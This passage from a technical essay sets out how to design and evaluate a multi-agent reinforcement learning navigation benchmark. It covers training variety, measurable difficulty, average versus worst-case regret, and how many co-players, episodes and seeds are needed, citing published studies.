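| Test: extrapolation in size | 0.05 or 0.12, with 1.0 |
| Test: extrapolation in acceleration | 0.08, with 0.6 or 1.5 |

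Interpolation uses values between those in training, and extrapolation uses values outside their range. The new combinations pair a size and an acceleration that each appeared in training, but never together. In each test, one controlled agent gets a new body while the others keep bodies from the training set.

All controlled agents run one shared policy, which receives the agent's own size and acceleration as inputs. If each body had its own network, there would be no network for a new body. Agents can see one another's sizes but have to infer accelerations from movement. Identifiers change at random between episodes, so a policy cannot recognise the fourth agent by its number.

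To separate the two effects, the tests first introduce new co-players with familiar bodies, then new bodies with familiar co-players, and finally both together.

### How much variety training needs

The main evidence on training variety comes from McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They used four games: gathering apples that regrow, navigating traffic, Overcooked and Capture the Flag.

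In the first experiment, agents trained with copies of themselves on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 computer-generated levels and then played 100 new ones. Each setting had ten training runs, or nine in Capture the Flag. In every game, the gap between scores on training levels and on new levels shrank as the number of training levels grew, and it was close to zero at about 1,000. Training on more levels sometimes lowered performance on the training levels. In Capture the Flag, the agents' Elo rating on new levels rose from 258 with one training level to 1,369 with 10,000, but their rating on a training level peaked at 1,245 with 100 levels and fell to 1,124 with 10,000.

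The second experiment used a single level and varied the number of agents that trained together from one to eight, or up to 16 in Capture the Flag. In larger populations, two agents chosen at random were more likely to act differently in the same situation. Agents from larger populations played better in Overcooked and in Capture the Flag, where the rating rose from 751 with one agent to 1,042 with four and 1,145 with 16. Population size made no significant difference in apple gathering or traffic navigation.

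The traffic result matters here because that game resembles the redesigned task. In it, eight agents must reach changing goals through narrow passages without colliding. McKee and colleagues did five runs per population size in this game, compared with 20 in Overcooked, so they could have missed a small effect, though there is no sign of one in their data. The agents also all learned by the same method from the same rewards. Adding a co-player that made no effort to avoid collisions might have had a larger effect than adding another agent of the same kind.

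McKee and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of variety directly, but Jha, Carvalho and colleagues did in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using Overcooked. They trained some agents by self-play in a vast range of generated kitchens and others with many partners in one kitchen, for 3 billion steps each. With new partners in five standard kitchens, the self-play agents did better on average, although they had never seen those kitchens and the other agents had trained in them. In 100 new kitchens, the agents trained in one kitchen scored zero. The self-play agents also scored 0.931 with new partners, compared with 0.955 for an ideal partner, in a small game where two agents must enter different goal squares, which is close to the problem of sharing out landmarks.

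Training in varied surroundings is not always enough, however. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. They tested every combination of familiar or new partners and familiar or new goal positions. Self-play agents trained with varied positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, the self-play agents earned about half as much as agents trained with varied positions and a population of frozen partners. The latter agents also learned to predict the next state of the game, which may account for part of their lead. The researchers held out only two of their eight partner agents, so the size of the gap could depend heavily on which two.

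The navigation task already draws new starting positions and landmarks for every episode. Whether varying the co-players as well improves generalisation is an open question, so the redesign trains each method twice for the same number of steps, once with all 12 training co-players and once with only one of them.

### Setting difficulty by measurement

The redesign defines its levels by quantities that anyone can calculate before training a policy, because labels such as "easy" and "hard" explain little about what makes a level difficult. One quantity is the share of episodes in which two agents start with the same nearest landmark, which a designer can set to 25%, 50% or 75% by choosing the starting positions. Another is how much time an agent has to spare. A Normal agent needs 28 steps to travel one unit from rest, which leaves 22 of the episode's 50 steps for going around other agents or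 changing its target.

A third quantity measures how much the co-player matters, but it requires trained policies. In *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024), the "level of influence" is the mutual information between an agent's return R and its co-player's policy θ, given the agent's own policy φ:

$$I(R;\theta\mid\varphi)=\sum_{\varphi}P(\varphi)\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(R\mid\theta,\varphi)\,\|\,P(R\mid\varphi)\big).$$

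D_KL measures how much the distribution of returns with one co-player differs from the distribution across all co-players. Suppose an agent meets two co-players equally often. The influence is 1 bit if the agent always succeeds with one and always fails with the other, 0.19 bits if it succeeds 75% of the time with one and 25% with the other, and zero if it succeeds equally often with both.

Chen and colleagues estimated the level of influence in four two-player games, each on three sizes of map, and compared it with the benefit of training in a population instead of by self-play. Within each game, the benefit tended to be larger on maps with higher influence (average correlation 0.85). This fits the finding that varied co-players help in some games and not others. But each correlation rests on only three maps, and even if influence and benefit were unrelated, three maps would give a correlation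 above 0.85 about 18% of the time. A pilot run of the redesigned task could show whether influence is high enough to make a test of co-players worthwhile.

To make scores comparable across levels, the design rescales returns as Melting Pot does, so that a random team scores 0 and a best response scores 100. It estimates these two returns separately for each combination of co-player and bodies, because some bodies limit what any policy can achieve. An agent with an acceleration of 0.6 can travel at most 1.13 units in an episode, compared with 1.88 for a Normal agent, and may be unable to reach a free landmark in time. If the two returns are almost equal, the combination cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones, and the designer should remove it before testing any method.

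### Average or worst case

The average over test co-players depends on how common each one is, and a benchmark rarely knows how common each would be in practice. Suppose two policies earn these returns:

| Co-player | Best response | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 90 | 88 | 72 |
| Nearest-landmark seeker | 80 | 78 | 66 |
| Fixed-order seeker | 75 | 38 | 60 |
| One that rams the others | 10 | 8 | 6 |
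| Average | – | 53 | 51 |
| Lowest return | – | 8 | 6 |
| Largest regret | – | 37 | 18 |

Policy A has the higher average return if all four co-players are equally common. If half the co-players are fixed-order seekers and the other three kinds are equally common, A averages 48 and B averages 54. The lowest return mostly reflects the ramming co-player, with which no policy can do well. Regret, the difference between the best response's return and the policy's own, gives that co-player little weight and shows A's failure with the fixed-order seeker.

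*Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents* (Smith, Anthony and colleagues, 2021) tested policies against 860 mixtures of five frozen opponents. If a policy does not change with the mixture, its expected return is the average of its returns against the individual opponents, weighted by how common each opponent is. Its average returns against the five opponents therefore determine its expected return for every mixture. A benchmark that publishes the average return with each co-player lets readers apply their own weights.

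Villin and colleagues use the worst case in training as well as in testing. Their minimax-Bayes method trains a policy on a mixture of co-players while shifting probability towards those with which the policy currently gets the lowest return, or has the most regret. They first tried it on a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with nine training co-players.

| How the method weights co-players | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
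|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| To raise the lowest return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| To reduce the largest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Each policy did best on the measure it trained for. The second policy mostly defects, which guarantees 1 point per round. Its regret of 9 is what we would expect when it plays a copy of itself, because two defectors earn 3 points each and two cooperators earn 12 each. This policy had the highest average of the three with 512 slightly altered versions of the training co-players, so the choice of training weights can also affect average results with new co-players.

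In a cooking game, the method that raises the lowest return had a better average with new partners than equal weighting (196 against 151) and a better lowest return (66 against 34). It also had a better average with training partners, where equal weighting should have had the advantage. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing weights act as a curriculum that speeds up learning, so part of the gain may have little to do with robustness. The regret version came second, perhaps because it estimated the best responses poorly.

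The theoretical guarantee covers mixtures of training co-players and gives a looser bound for co-players close to them. If a new co-player's action probabilities differ from a training co-player's by a total of 0.01 in every situation, the bound allows the return over 50 steps to differ by up to 12.5 times the largest single-step reward. Only testing can show how the agent performs with a new kind of co-player.

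The redesign reports the average and largest regret for each group of test co-players. It reports the lowest return only where a low return could do real damage.

### How many co-players, episodes and training runs

Suppose that a policy's score varies between co-players with a standard deviation σ_c of 10 points, and between episodes with the same co-player with a standard deviation σ_e of 20. With K co-players and *m* episodes for each, the standard error of the average is

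$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Km}}.$$

With five co-players and 64 episodes each, the error is √(20 + 1.25) = 4.6 points. With twenty co-players and 16 episodes each, the error is √(5 + 1.25) = 2.5 points, for the same total of 320 episodes. Running more episodes with the same five co-players could never bring the error below √20, or about 4.5 points.

The formula treats co-players as independent draws from a wider population. The five fixed-order seekers share one script, so they may count for little more than one new co-player. An average over two new kinds of co-player is weak evidence about a third, however many variants of each the test includes.

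Estimating the largest regret takes more episodes per co-player than estimating the average regret. With 16 episodes, the average score with each co-player has a standard error of 5 points. Even if a policy were equally good with all 20 co-players, the lowest of the 20 averages would typically be about 9 points too low by chance. It is fairer to find the worst co-player in one batch of episodes and measure the regret with that co-player in a fresh batch.

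So far the calculation describes one trained policy. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a learning algorithm to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to one animal. Agents from the same algorithm differ because they start with different random weights and have different experiences. A claim about a method therefore needs several training runs. If S runs with different seeds each play with all K co-players, and σ_s is the standard deviation between runs, then

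$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{SKm}}.$$

This omits a term for the possibility that some runs may do better with particular co-players. The table uses assumed values of 8 points for σ_s and 16 for *m*.

| Training runs | Co-players | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 320 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,600 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 40 | 3,200 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 3,200 | 3.4 |

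With five runs, doubling the number of runs helps more than doubling the number of co-players, although it also doubles the amount of training. More episodes cannot make up for too few runs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a paper on training language models, likewise treats the training seed as the unit of analysis and repeated tests of one trained policy as repeated measurements.

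Small differences between methods need many runs. For a difference Δ between two methods, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual approximation is

$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs per method. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation between runs of about 5 percentage points, at which a 5-point gain needs 16 runs per method and a 2-point gain about 99. With the 8 points assumed here, a 10-point difference needs 11 runs and a 5-point difference 41. Both methods should face the same co-players and bodies, so that variation in difficulty that affects them equally cancels out.

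Recent guidance recommends reporting uncertainty in ways that suit skewed results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed results, are often more reliable than intervals that assume a normal distribution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging, so that an unusually lucky or unlucky training run has less influence. The redesign uses the interquartile mean only across runs, because using it across co-players would discard those with which a policy fails.

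The 18 conditions also allow 153 pairwise comparisons. If none of the conditions really differed, about eight of these comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The designer should therefore choose a few comparisons before seeing any results, such as the five changes to the fourth agent, and correct the significance levels for the number of comparisons chosen.
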